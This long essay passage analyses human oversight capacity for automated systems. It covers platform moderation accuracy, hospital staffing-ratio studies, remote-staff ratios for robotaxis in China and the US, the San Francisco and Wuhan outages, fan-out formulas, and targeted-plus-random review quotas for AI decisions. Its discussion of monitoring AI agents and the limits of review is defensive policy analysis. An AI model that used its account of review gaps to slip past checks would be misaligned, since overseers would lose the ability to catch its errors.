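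The same reasoning applies to harmful content that stays up. If the platform agrees to remove 140,000 posts after users report them, the software missed at least that many. Even if all of its million removals were correct, its recall would be at most 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7%. Any harmful posts that nobody reported would lower the figure further.

The reversals must concern the same removals that the accuracy figure describes. BOL News' *TikTok updates users on policy enforcement in Q4 2025 results* reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide and reinstated 8.4 million in the last quarter of 2025. The reinstated videos equal 4.8% of the removals, twice the error rate implied by TikTok's EU figures. But the worldwide and EU figures cover different sets of videos, and some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter. The comparison therefore doesn't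 prove that TikTok's European figure is wrong, but it is a reason to ask the company for matching records.

The DSA provides little basis for this test. It requires platforms to report how accurate their software was, but not to set a target in advance, so appeal results can't be checked against one. It also leaves "accuracy" undefined. A platform could define it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal, and then improve its score by rejecting more appeals.

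Comparing reversals with the results of an audit doesn't solve this problem, because the comparison can expose a bad audit but not bad moderation. Suppose an audit finds that between 2% and 4% of a million removals were wrong, or at most 40,000. If the platform has reversed 50,000, either the audit or the appeal records must contain an error. But if moderation gets worse and the audit measures this correctly, the audit's upper limit rises too, so the comparison doesn't reveal the decline.

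## Staffing ratios for nurses and anaesthetists

Researchers have tested staffing ratios more thoroughly in hospitals than in content moderation, and one hospital test provides the best evidence that a required ratio can improve results. On 1 July 2016, the Australian state of Queensland began requiring 27 public hospitals to staff their general medical and surgical wards for adults with an average of at least one nurse for every four patients on morning and afternoon shifts, and one for every seven at night.

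### Queensland's hospitals before and after the law

*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared the 27 Queensland hospitals that had a required ratio with 28 others in the state that treated similar patients but had none. The study used hospital and death records for about 489,000 patients, from the year before the law and from 2018. Nurses reported their workloads in surveys just before the law took effect and two years later.

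| Change after the law | Hospitals with required ratios | Comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of death within 30 days | 11% lower | 7% higher (could be chance) |
| Odds of readmission within 7 days | No change | 6% higher |
| Length of stay | Shorter, by about 5% more than in the comparison hospitals | Shorter |

If the comparison hospitals show what would have happened without the law, the ratios cut the odds of death by about 17% (0.89 divided by 1.07), with a rough confidence interval of 7% to 26%. *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021), a presentation of the same study, estimates that the hospitals with ratios avoided 145 deaths, 255 readmissions and 29,222 days in hospital. The shorter stays and avoided readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

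Staffing improved, though the data on it are more limited. About 30% of the nurses replied to each survey, and only 36 of the 55 hospitals had enough responses for a reliable estimate. Among those 36, the number with more than 4.5 patients per nurse fell from 30 before the law to 21 afterwards, with most of the change in hospitals subject to the ratios.

McHugh and colleagues also estimate that one patient fewer per nurse reduced the odds of death by 7%. At that rate, a 17% reduction would take about two and a half fewer patients per nurse, which seems a large change for hospitals aiming for four patients per nurse. Either the 7% is too low (its confidence interval runs from 1% to 14%) or something besides nurse numbers helped. Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, warn that studies of a single staff group can overestimate its effect.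 If the Queensland hospitals also hired more doctors, for instance, some of the reduction attributed to nurses may be due to the doctors.

The state chose which hospitals had to comply, and those hospitals treated more patients on average than the others. Comparing each group with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences like this. But with only one measurement before the law, the study can't show whether death rates were already falling faster in the hospitals with ratios. Queensland's health department helped fund the study, which evaluated the department's own policy. Even so, the study is much stronger evidence than a simple comparison of well-staffed and poorly staffed hospitals.

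California has required hospitals to meet minimum nurse-to-patient ratios since 2004. The law clearly raised staffing, but studies of its effect on patients have had mixed results.

### Time to notice that a patient is getting worse

Before the Queensland law, nearly one nurse in three said their ward had too few staff to detect early signs that a patient was deteriorating. When workloads fell by one patient per nurse, the odds that a nurse reported too little time to detect these signs fell by 13%, and the odds of reporting too little time to complete necessary care fell by 16%. These are nurses' own reports, but they suggest that the ratio helped nurses notice problems and deal with them.

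A ratio's effect also depends on which staff it counts. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* followed 138,133 patients on English wards. Each day a patient spent with fewer registered nurses than the ward's average raised the risk of death by 3%. Low numbers of nursing assistants were also associated with more deaths, but so were high numbers, perhaps because wards bring in assistants when patients are very ill or nurses are scarce. A rule that counted nurses and assistants alike would let a hospital comply by hiring whichever was cheaper, and this study gives little reason to expect extra assistants to reduce deaths as much as extra nurses would.

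### One anaesthetist for up to four operations

Supervising several AI agents at once resembles anaesthesia more than ward nursing. In many American operations, a nurse anaesthetist stays with the patient throughout, while an anaesthetist, who is a doctor, directs several such operations at once. Medicare, the public insurer, recognises this arrangement for two to four simultaneous operations. Its rules, as published by the American Society of Anesthesiologists, require the doctor to examine each patient beforehand, set the anaesthetic plan, check in frequently and stay available for emergencies. The doctor must also take part personally in the most demanding steps, including induction, when the patient loses consciousness, and emergence, when the patient wakes.

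*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) examined 578,815 major operations, excluding heart surgery, at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The researchers used sign-in and sign-out times to calculate how many operations each patient's anaesthetist was covering on average. They compared the share of patients who died within 30 days or had one of six kinds of major complication across different levels of coverage.

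| Operations covered at once | Patients | Deaths or major complications, adjusted for risk |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

Another 48,555 patients had an anaesthetist who covered only their operation. The last row has one more death or major complication per 145 patients than the first, or about 460 more among its 67,010 patients. The abstract gives only the combined rate, so the difference may not include any extra deaths.

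The hospitals did not assign anaesthetists at random. The researchers matched operations on recorded features of the patient, the procedure and the hospital, but unrecorded differences could still bias the result in either direction. Sachin Kheterpal, an anaesthetist quoted in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*, says that covering four rooms should be reserved for situations doctors think are safe. If hospitals follow that advice for reasons that don't appear in the records, the study understates the risk. But an anaesthetist may cover four rooms because the whole hospital is short of staff that day. Too few nurses on the ward afterwards could then cause the complications, and the study could overstate the risk.

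A modest bias could explain the difference of 0.19 percentage points between the first two rows, but it would less easily explain the difference of 0.69 points for the busiest anaesthetists. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* notes that the researchers excluded operations in which trainee doctors had a large role, so the result may not apply to hospitals where trainees give much of the anaesthesia.

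The type of patient probably matters as well, and a single ratio for all operations doesn't account for it. Surgeons sometimes start a second operation while junior colleagues finish the less critical parts of the first. Harvard Gazette's *Overlapping surgeries mostly safe* (2019) reports that researchers found this was no riskier for most patients, but led to slightly more deaths and complications among high-risk and cardiac patients.

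### When several patients need the supervisor at once

A ratio describes an average workload, but a supervisor can fail because two patients urgently need them at once. *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions* (Epstein and Dexter, 2012) estimates how often this would happen, using a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. For each minute, Epstein and Dexter counted the patients who needed an anaesthetist present because of induction, emergence, certain other procedures or a dangerous change such as low oxygen. They assumed any free anaesthetist could help in any room.

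With one anaesthetist for every two rooms, a hospital would have had too few anaesthetists for at least five minutes on 35% of days. With one for every three rooms, such as eight for 24 rooms, this would have happened on 99% of days.

Most of these shortages would have caused delays rather than injuries. Dangerous changes in a patient's condition accounted for only about 15% of the critical minutes, and a patient who isn't yet asleep can usually wait. The calculation also didn't record what the anaesthetists did. Still, it shows that Medicare's limit of four can conflict with the duties attached to it. An anaesthetist with three patients ready at the same time can't take part in all three inductions unless two of the patients wait or a colleague steps in.

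Demand nearly always peaked by 8 a.m., when many operations started together. When Epstein and Dexter left out those first starts, as if the hospital had staggered them or brought in extra anaesthetists for the morning, the share of days with a shortage at one anaesthetist per three rooms fell from 99% to 14%. It rose to 62% when they included staff breaks, so the hospital would have needed more people to cover lunch. With one anaesthetist per two rooms, the share was 2% even with breaks.

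The same problem can arise with AI agents. In an invented example, suppose each agent needs its supervisor's full attention 10% of the time, at independent moments. Someone supervising four agents will have two or more needing attention at once about 5% of the time, or 25 minutes in an eight-hour day. With eight agents, this rises to 19%, or about an hour and a half. If the supervisor starts all the agents together on similar tasks, they are likely to need help at the same time more often.

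### A nursing-home minimum that never took effect

In May 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, set a staffing minimum for American nursing homes. The rule required a registered nurse on site at all times and at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. Registered nurses had to provide at least 0.55 of those hours and nurse aides at least 2.45.

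For a home with 100 residents, that comes to 348 hours of care a day, or an average of between 14 and 15 staff on duty. Each staff member would have about seven residents, and each registered nurse about 44. This is far fewer staff per person than on a Queensland ward, though nursing-home residents usually need less medical care than hospital patients.

The rule was to take effect in stages between 2026 and 2029, with later deadlines for rural homes. According to Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025), Republican-led states and industry groups sued to stop it. Two federal courts struck down its main provisions in 2025, and in July Congress barred CMS from enforcing them until the end of September 2034. CMS then withdrew the requirements in its *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025). Homes went back to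 an older rule requiring a registered nurse for at least eight consecutive hours a day.

CMS had come to think the minimum was too uniform, because it ignored how ill a home's residents were and how many nurses lived nearby. Rural and tribal homes said they couldn't find enough staff and might have to close. The agency also cited a projected national shortage of 295,800 nurses. A ratio doesn't increase the number of nurses, so where they are scarce, a home can comply only by hiring staff away from other employers or admitting fewer residents.

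CMS estimates that repealing the staffing minimum for nursing homes will save about $55 billion over ten years and cost Medicare about $3.3 billion. In Queensland, the savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions exceeded the cost of the nurses. An American nursing home would pay for extra staff, while much of the financial benefit of healthier residents would go to insurers. The CMS totals explain why the homes fought the minimum, but they don't show that its costs to society outweighed its benefits, because they leave out the effect on insurers other than Medicare and the value of better care for residents.

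CMS never enforced the minimum, so the rule's history can't show whether it would have helped residents. Even when a ratio stays in force, many hospitals may not comply. South Korea's law requires two nurses for every five patients, but only 63% of its larger hospitals complied in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*.

### What a person watching software lacks

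Ward nurses give medicines, change dressings and help people out of bed, as well as watching for signs that patients are getting worse. An extra nurse can therefore benefit patients even on a day when nobody deteriorates, and the Queensland study doesn't separate this benefit from that of better monitoring. A person who only watches AI agents improves nothing unless they notice an error and get it fixed, so the same ratio would probably achieve less for AI agents than on a hospital ward.

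Caring for patients also gives nurses information. While helping a patient wash, a nurse may notice that he is confused or short of breath, even if she hadn't set out to check. Someone watching software usually sees only a log or a summary, and may see it only after the work has finished.

In the operating theatre, a nurse anaesthetist stays with the patient when the anaesthetist is elsewhere, and can start treatment and call for help if blood pressure falls. A person supervising four AI agents has no such colleague watching each one. An agent can ask for help, but the agents that Wang and colleagues studied often failed to act on evidence of a mistake. A separate monitoring program could alert the supervisor, but only to the errors it detects.

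Anaesthetists also know in advance that induction and emergence will need their attention. An agent's most important error may be an ordinary-looking step early in a long task, so its supervisor has no comparable way to know when to pay attention.

A ward patient may deteriorate over hours, whereas an agent can delete a database in seconds. A supervisor can often stop software with one click, which is quicker than treating a patient, but may do so only after the damage is done unless the agent has to wait for permission before such an action. This limits the protection that any ratio can provide if it relies on people stepping in, including one that sets the number of vehicles per operator.

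## Remote staff per robotaxi

China sets a minimum of one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis, which is probably the clearest staffing ratio a government has written for an AI system. Under the Ministry of Transport's 2023 trial guidelines, a company may use remote officers instead of one in each taxi only if the city government approves, and the taxis must stay within designated areas. The officers must know the routes, retrain when the driving software changes and be able to take control of a taxi in an emergency.

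The ratio may apply to very few taxis, though. The guidelines allow remote officers only for "fully autonomous" taxis and require an officer inside every "highly automated" one. Draft rules from Xiamen's industry bureau, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）*, define a highly automated car as one that drives itself under certain conditions, and a fully automated car as one that can handle any road a human driver can. By that definition, robotaxis that keep to particular districts are only highly automated. Companies such as Pony.ai nevertheless carry passengers in Chinese cities with no staff in the car, so officials may be interpreting "fully autonomous" loosely or approving these services under separate local schemes.

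Local authorities may also set stricter requirements than the guidelines. Xiamen's draft would require a driver inside every vehicle to watch the car and the road at all times, and companies would have to be able to monitor their vehicles remotely. The draft doesn't specify a number of remote staff, but it would require a company that enters several vehicles to put at least 10% of them, chosen at random, through tests.

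CSET, which published an English translation of the national guidelines, had found no final version by October 2025. China has since released a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) reports that manufacturers will have to test their software in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads before deploying it. In August 2026 lawmakers also began reviewing a new chapter of the traffic law. It would make the manufacturer or importer deal with any violation while a car is driving itself, according to Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law* (2026). None of these reports mentions a ratio of remote staff to vehicles.

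Wong interviewed remote staff at Pony.ai for *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. When a car requests help, for example at a road closure where a traffic officer is turning vehicles away, they look at the scene and suggest another route, which the car's software carries out. They never steer or brake. This does not seem to meet the guidelines' requirement that remote officers be able to take control, unless an instruction to the software counts as control.

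### One agent for 43 vehicles

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives unusually specific figures for an American operator. In February 2026, the company had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for about every 43 vehicles. The Chinese ratio would require 1,000 people on duty for the same fleet.

The ratio depends on which workers and vehicles one counts. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes about 290 people working 40 hours a week, so Waymo probably has around ten vehicles per remote employee. Some of the 3,000 vehicles are charging or under repair at any moment, so there are fewer than 43 on the road per agent on duty. Wong reports a Goldman Sachs estimate of six vehicles per remote worker today, rising to 26 by 2035. If those figures include all remote employees, today's six isn't far from Waymo's ten. If they include only people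 on duty, Waymo has already passed the 2035 forecast.

### Watching, answering and driving

The meaning of a ratio also depends on what the remote staff do. In the table, each request for help is assumed to take a person 30 seconds.

| What the remote worker does | One person per 3 vehicles | One person per 43 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Watches continuously | 20 minutes of attention per vehicle each hour | 84 seconds per vehicle each hour |
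| Answers requests | Up to 40 requests per vehicle each hour | Fewer than three requests per vehicle each hour |
| Drives remotely | One vehicle has a driver and two don't | One vehicle has a driver and 42 don't |

Someone who watches continuously can in principle notice a mistake that the car's software has missed, although 84 seconds an hour leaves little chance of that. Staff who answer requests see only the situations in which the software detects that it may need help. If the software misreads a junction without detecting a problem, it sends no request and nobody looks, however many people are hired to answer requests.

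In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about their remote staff. The trucking company Aurora replied that its staff can only give information and advice, which the truck acts on only if it can do so safely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo described a similar arrangement. Its agents wait in a shared pool instead of watching particular cars. They deal with a request, usually within seconds, and return to the pool. Waymo also has a tool that lets staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but it had never used the tool outside training when it replied.

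Tesla gives its remote staff more control. According to its reply, they may, as a last resort, take over a car that has stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. While driving, a staff member can attend to only that vehicle, whatever the official ratio.

### How many vehicles one person can help

Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of machines that one person can handle, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops paying attention to it. Interaction effort is roughly the time that each intervention takes. Together they give the share of a person's time that one robot uses up:

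share of time per robot = interaction effort / (interaction effort + neglect time)

Fan-out is one divided by that share, which simplifies to:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction effort + 1

The one added in the fan-out formula counts the robot that the person is helping at that moment. If a person has to drive a vehicle remotely the whole time, neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is one.

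Suppose a fleet has 3,000 vehicles on the road, and each request takes 30 seconds. If each vehicle sends one request an hour, it runs alone for 59.5 minutes between requests. One person can handle 120 vehicles, so the fleet needs 25 people. If each vehicle sends four requests an hour, it runs alone for only 14.5 minutes at a time. One person can handle 30 vehicles, so the fleet needs 100 people.

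With 70 people, this fleet can handle up to 2.8 requests per vehicle-hour, so it has plenty of spare staff when each car sends one request an hour. At four, the fleet would send 12,000 requests an hour and staff could answer only 8,400. If cars stop while they wait and so send no new requests, the queue eventually levels off, but by then about 900 cars, nearly a third of the fleet, are standing still, each for more than six minutes.

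The formula gives an average, and random variation around it is small in a large fleet. If 25 people are busy on average and requests arrive independently, more than 40 will rarely be busy at once. Seventy people are too few only when a common cause makes many cars request help at the same time, just as requests for anaesthetists bunch together at 8 a.m.

Olsen and Goodrich also point out that interaction effort rises with fan-out, because a person who switches between many robots has to work out what each one is doing before helping it. Neglect time can be misleading too, since slowing a robot down makes it safe to ignore for longer. A taxi company could similarly get a high fan-out from cars that stop whenever they're unsure, if it doesn't count blocked lanes as failures. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model that they report is more accurate than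 those based on neglect time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2026) puts Waymo's fleet there at 800 to 1,000 robotaxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests led to a backlog, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

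The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) records 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer by Waymo's cars. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive in person. The head of the city's emergency department later complained that police and other responders had to move robotaxis themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars.

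This is close to what we would expect from the invented fleet. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, 70 agents could have finished them in 50 minutes. The day's total was probably manageable, but too much of it arrived at once. Some requests may also have taken much longer than 30 seconds. Waymo assigns a request only to agents with the right certification, so the number who could help may have been well below 70.

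In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith offers other possible explanations. The power cut might have disrupted the wireless link, or the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Companies may also be poor at sorting and assigning requests when they get more than they can handle, which would make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived could have left a car stuck behind one that was still waiting for help. Waymo's later account supports the backlog explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

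Smith also argues that if a car simply pauses in a traffic lane while it waits, it may not deserve its Level 4 classification, which is for systems that can reach a safe state without human help. A shortage of staff would be much less serious if the car pulled over first.

Waymo's main remedy was a software change that gave the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. In the fan-out formula, this lengthens neglect time, and it works even when the whole fleet meets the same problem at once, but nobody checks the crossings that used to prompt a request. Waymo also paused its service that day, a step that reduces the load immediately. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer cars available if necessary. This keeps the ratio in line with demand when there's no time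 to bring in more people.

Pony.ai's staff faced a similar peak in September 2025, when a hailstorm in Beijing made many cars pull over at once. One remote worker spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers still inside. Because the cars had pulled over by themselves, passengers were not sitting in moving traffic while they waited for a call.

### When about 100 cars stopped in Wuhan

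On 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suddenly stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic. CarExpert reports that Apollo Go blamed "network issues" without explaining further, and links at least three accidents to the disruption. The cars' emergency systems reportedly also failed.

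At one officer per three taxis, about 33 people would have been responsible for the stopped cars. If the cars had lost their connection, even one remote worker per car could not have told them to pull over, though staff might still have phoned the passengers or sent someone to move the cars. If the fault lay elsewhere, for instance in a central computer that went down while the link to the cars still worked, more staff might have helped. Baidu has not publicly explained the failure, so it's impossible to know which happened.

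Protection against this kind of failure has to come from crews on the ground and from the car itself, which should be able to leave the traffic lane without help. Several American companies told Markey that their vehicles pull over or stop safely if they lose contact. The 2023 guidelines require Chinese operators to write emergency plans and hold regular drills.

After the Wuhan incident, ministries told local governments to inspect their road-testing programmes and fix any problems they found, according to Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026). Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the authorities also suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles. But Pony.ai and a rival, WeRide, kept adding hundreds of cars that spring, according to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory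 Pause* (2026).

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote staff can also make things worse. Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus that has its stop sign out. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed such a bus.

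In this case, the car requested help at the right moment, but the person who responded gave a wrong answer, and the car acted on it. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The software can do that when the car's sensors contradict the advice, for instance by detecting a cyclist in the way. The safeguard is much weaker when the car requests help because it can't interpret what its sensors detect.

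The accuracy of the answers therefore matters as much as the number of people giving them. If the invented fleet sends 3,000 requests an hour and staff answer 99.9% correctly, they still give three wrong answers an hour. Most would cause a detour at worst. For the few types of question where a wrong answer could injure someone, the company could have two people answer separately and keep the car waiting if they disagree. At one request per vehicle-hour, doing this for every request would take only 50 people.

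Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, as content moderation companies do. An agent who makes a mistake loses their certification until they've had more training, and team leads review a sample of past requests. Tesla's team leads also audit randomly chosen requests. Neither company said in its reply how often its team leads found a wrong answer.

### What the companies would not tell Markey

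According to Markey's report, none of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without that figure, nobody outside Waymo can use the fan-out formula to tell whether its 70 agents are plenty or barely enough.

Waymo called the number a trade secret that would show competitors how fast its software is improving. It also argued that the count means little because the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. May Mobility warned that companies have no standard way of counting, so comparisons could mislead. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies.

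These are fair objections to ranking companies by raw counts, but they don't justify publishing nothing. A company could report how many requests a person answered, how long cars waited and how often the answer was wrong. Waymo also treats its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, even though the average can be worked out from numbers in its letter. It still keeps secret how the ratio varies by city and hour, which would be more useful for judging whether the company can handle peak demand.

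Motional came closest to an answer. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6%. This suggests that its software has become much better at this task, but the change in share doesn't show whether the total number of remote interactions went up or down.

Markey also criticises Waymo for using remote staff abroad, which none of the other six companies do. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence instead of an American one. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. The median delay for messages between a car and the overseas centres is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for the American ones. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving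 dangerous. But an extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a worker takes several seconds to answer a question, and a car can lose far more time waiting in a queue. It seems more serious if the worker doesn't know the American rule about school buses, but Markey's office doesn't know where the worker in the school bus case was based or what licence they held.

Waymo's small remote staff doesn't mean its cars are unsafe, because the software does nearly all the driving. The company reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles. But that crash rate doesn't measure how well the company would cope if hundreds of cars needed help at once.

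### American rules since the power cut

California updated its rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. According to the California State Assembly, the rules distinguish a remote driver, who performs some or all of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives information or advice. Both need training and a valid driving licence, which may be foreign. The Assembly's account includes no required number of staff per vehicle.

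Instead, the rules set how quickly a company has to respond. Since July 2026, someone who can see what the vehicle is doing has had to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. Officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an emergency zone, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, according to The Robot Report. A company whose cars often get stuck needs more staff to meet these limits than one whose cars rarely do. Regulators will learn most from how companies perform during an emergency, since almost any company can answer quickly when few calls are coming in.

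Companies must also report "vehicle immobilizations", including how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The term covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away, so a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes, gets an answer from a remote assistant and then drives on doesn't seem to count. The Assembly notes that Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips after the power cut, so many of the 1,593 stops might never have appeared in these reports.

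The rules also cap driving time, but only for remote drivers of heavy trucks, who may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period. Remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit. Companies set their own schedules for remote assistants. Aurora's work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

Texas tightened its rules in June 2026 after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. Operators will need a licence and an emergency response plan, as EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports. A Minneapolis proposal would go much further by requiring a person behind the wheel of every Waymo. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, finds that its main purpose is to protect drivers' jobs and its second is safety. Someone in the driver's seat could have moved a stalled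 car out of the way in San Francisco or Wuhan, even with no network connection. But on ordinary days, that person would have to stay alert for hours while the car needed no help.

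## Designing review quotas for AI decisions

The invented system that makes 100,000 decisions a day gets 1,000 of them wrong. Its operator has enough staff to review 5,000 decisions a day, and the reviewers recognise 60% of the errors they see. If the operator picks those decisions at random, the reviewers catch about 30 errors a day. The same staff can catch many more if the operator uses a different rule to pick decisions.

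### Targeted review plus a random share

Suppose a risk score picks out the riskiest 10,000 decisions, which contain 600 of the 1,000 errors. The operator spends 4,000 reviews on a random selection from this group and 1,000 on a random selection from the other 90,000:

- riskiest 10,000: 4,000/10,000 × 600 × 0.6 = 144 errors caught
- other 90,000: 1,000/90,000 × 400 × 0.6 ≈ 3 errors caught

The total is about 147 caught errors a day, nearly five times as many as before. Using all 5,000 reviews on the risky group would catch 180, so the operator misses about 33 more errors a day by reviewing some decisions at random. But the random reviews provide the only evidence about the decisions scored as safe. That group actually contains 400 errors, and the table shows what the operator could conclude about it from a typical day's reviews.

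| Use of the 5,000 reviews | Errors caught | Estimated errors in the lower-risk 90,000 (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 30 | 210 to 700 |
| 4,000 targeted, 1,000 random | 147 | 90 to 1,300 |
| All targeted | 180 | No estimate |

The estimate under the mixed plan is poor because it relies on only about three recognised errors. Thirty days of random reviews would narrow the range to roughly 310 to 490 errors a day, provided the system doesn't change during that period.

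The plan is also fairly safe if the risk score is bad. If the score is no better than chance, the "riskiest" group contains only 100 errors, and reviewers catch 24 there and six elsewhere, the same total of 30 as with purely random review. If the score is worse than chance and the top group contains only 20 errors, reviewers catch about 11 in total. But they would find six or seven errors a day in the random share instead of three, and the operator would notice within a week or two. An operator that reviewed only the top group would see very few errors and might conclude that the system was excellent.

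These figures assume that reviewers are equally careful with both groups. About 6% of the risky decisions are wrong, compared with 0.4% of the others, so the low-prevalence effect could make reviewers miss more of the errors in the random share. The operator should therefore mix the two groups without showing reviewers which is which. MASAI deliberately showed radiologists the risk score, but a programme that uses the random share to measure errors needs reviewers to check that share just as carefully.

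The best number of targeted reviews depends on what an error costs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that a review is worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds the chance that one remains after the review, plus the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error. Suppose a five-minute review costs $3, an error costs $100, and reviewers fix 60% of errors. Review then pays only for decisions with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, which includes the average decision in the risky group. Reviewing the average decision in the other group would pay only if an error cost more than about $1,100, so the random reviews there have to be justified by the information they provide.

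Cutting the random share too far can create more work for reviewers. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested a scheme that lets software handle transactions alone only while recent audits show that the risk is acceptable. On one set of transactions, auditing 10% of the automated decisions meant that people reviewed 23.2% of all transactions. Auditing only 5% raised this to 27.0%, because there was less evidence to justify automation and the scheme sent more cases to people. When 30% were audited, people reviewed 37.6%. On two other sets, people reviewed nearly everything when audit rates were low.

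### Quotas that rise and fall

Factories that test samples from each batch often test more after bad batches and less after a run of good ones. A review quota for AI can work the same way. The smear rules similarly reset a screener's slide limit every six months, and a risk-limiting audit keeps counting until the evidence is strong enough.

Utah is testing a review quota for prescription renewals that falls over time. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions that a clinician has already issued. In the first of three phases, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. Descriptions of the later steps differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors will check the first 250 patients in real time and the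 next 1,000 afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports a review of 250 renewals for each category of medication, then of 10% of later interactions.

The difference matters because the pilot covers 191 drugs. If the quota counts patients, 250 reviews average little more than one per drug, so a systematic error with one uncommon drug could easily go unnoticed. Even finding no errors in 250 reviews would rule out only an error rate above 1.2%, or above 2% if doctors recognised 60% of errors. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that an operator needs 352 consecutive reviews without an error to be confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

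Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still checking every case seven months into the pilot. They had agreed with 91% of the software's recommendations to renew, and when they asked for more information, a second doctor usually thought the renewal was fine. These are Doctronic's own doctors, and agreement isn't the same as accuracy, but the state has begun an independent review. Keeping the quota at 100% during that review seems sensible, and it shows that reductions in a quota can depend on evidence instead of a fixed schedule.

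Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turn the idea into an algorithm. The operator sets a limit on the share of the AI's errors that nobody reviews, such as 10%. People review every decision with a confidence score below some threshold, plus a random share of the others, such as 5%. The threshold then moves:

- An error found in the random share raises the threshold a lot, so people review more. At 5%, each such error stands for about 20, of which nobody reviewed 19.
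- An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly, because it shows that the targeting is working.

With these numbers, one error found in the random share moves the threshold by the same amount as 170 errors found below it. This is the right balance for a 10% limit on unreviewed errors, because those 171 errors plus 19 unreviewed ones make 190, and 19 is 10% of 190.

In the long run, the method keeps the share of unreviewed errors within the limit no matter how poor the confidence score is, because a poor score leads to more reviews. Random review would have to cover 90% of decisions to meet the same limit. In tests on harmful chatbot requests, interview transcripts and image labels, the share of unreviewed errors was generally close to the limit, though slightly above it in some.

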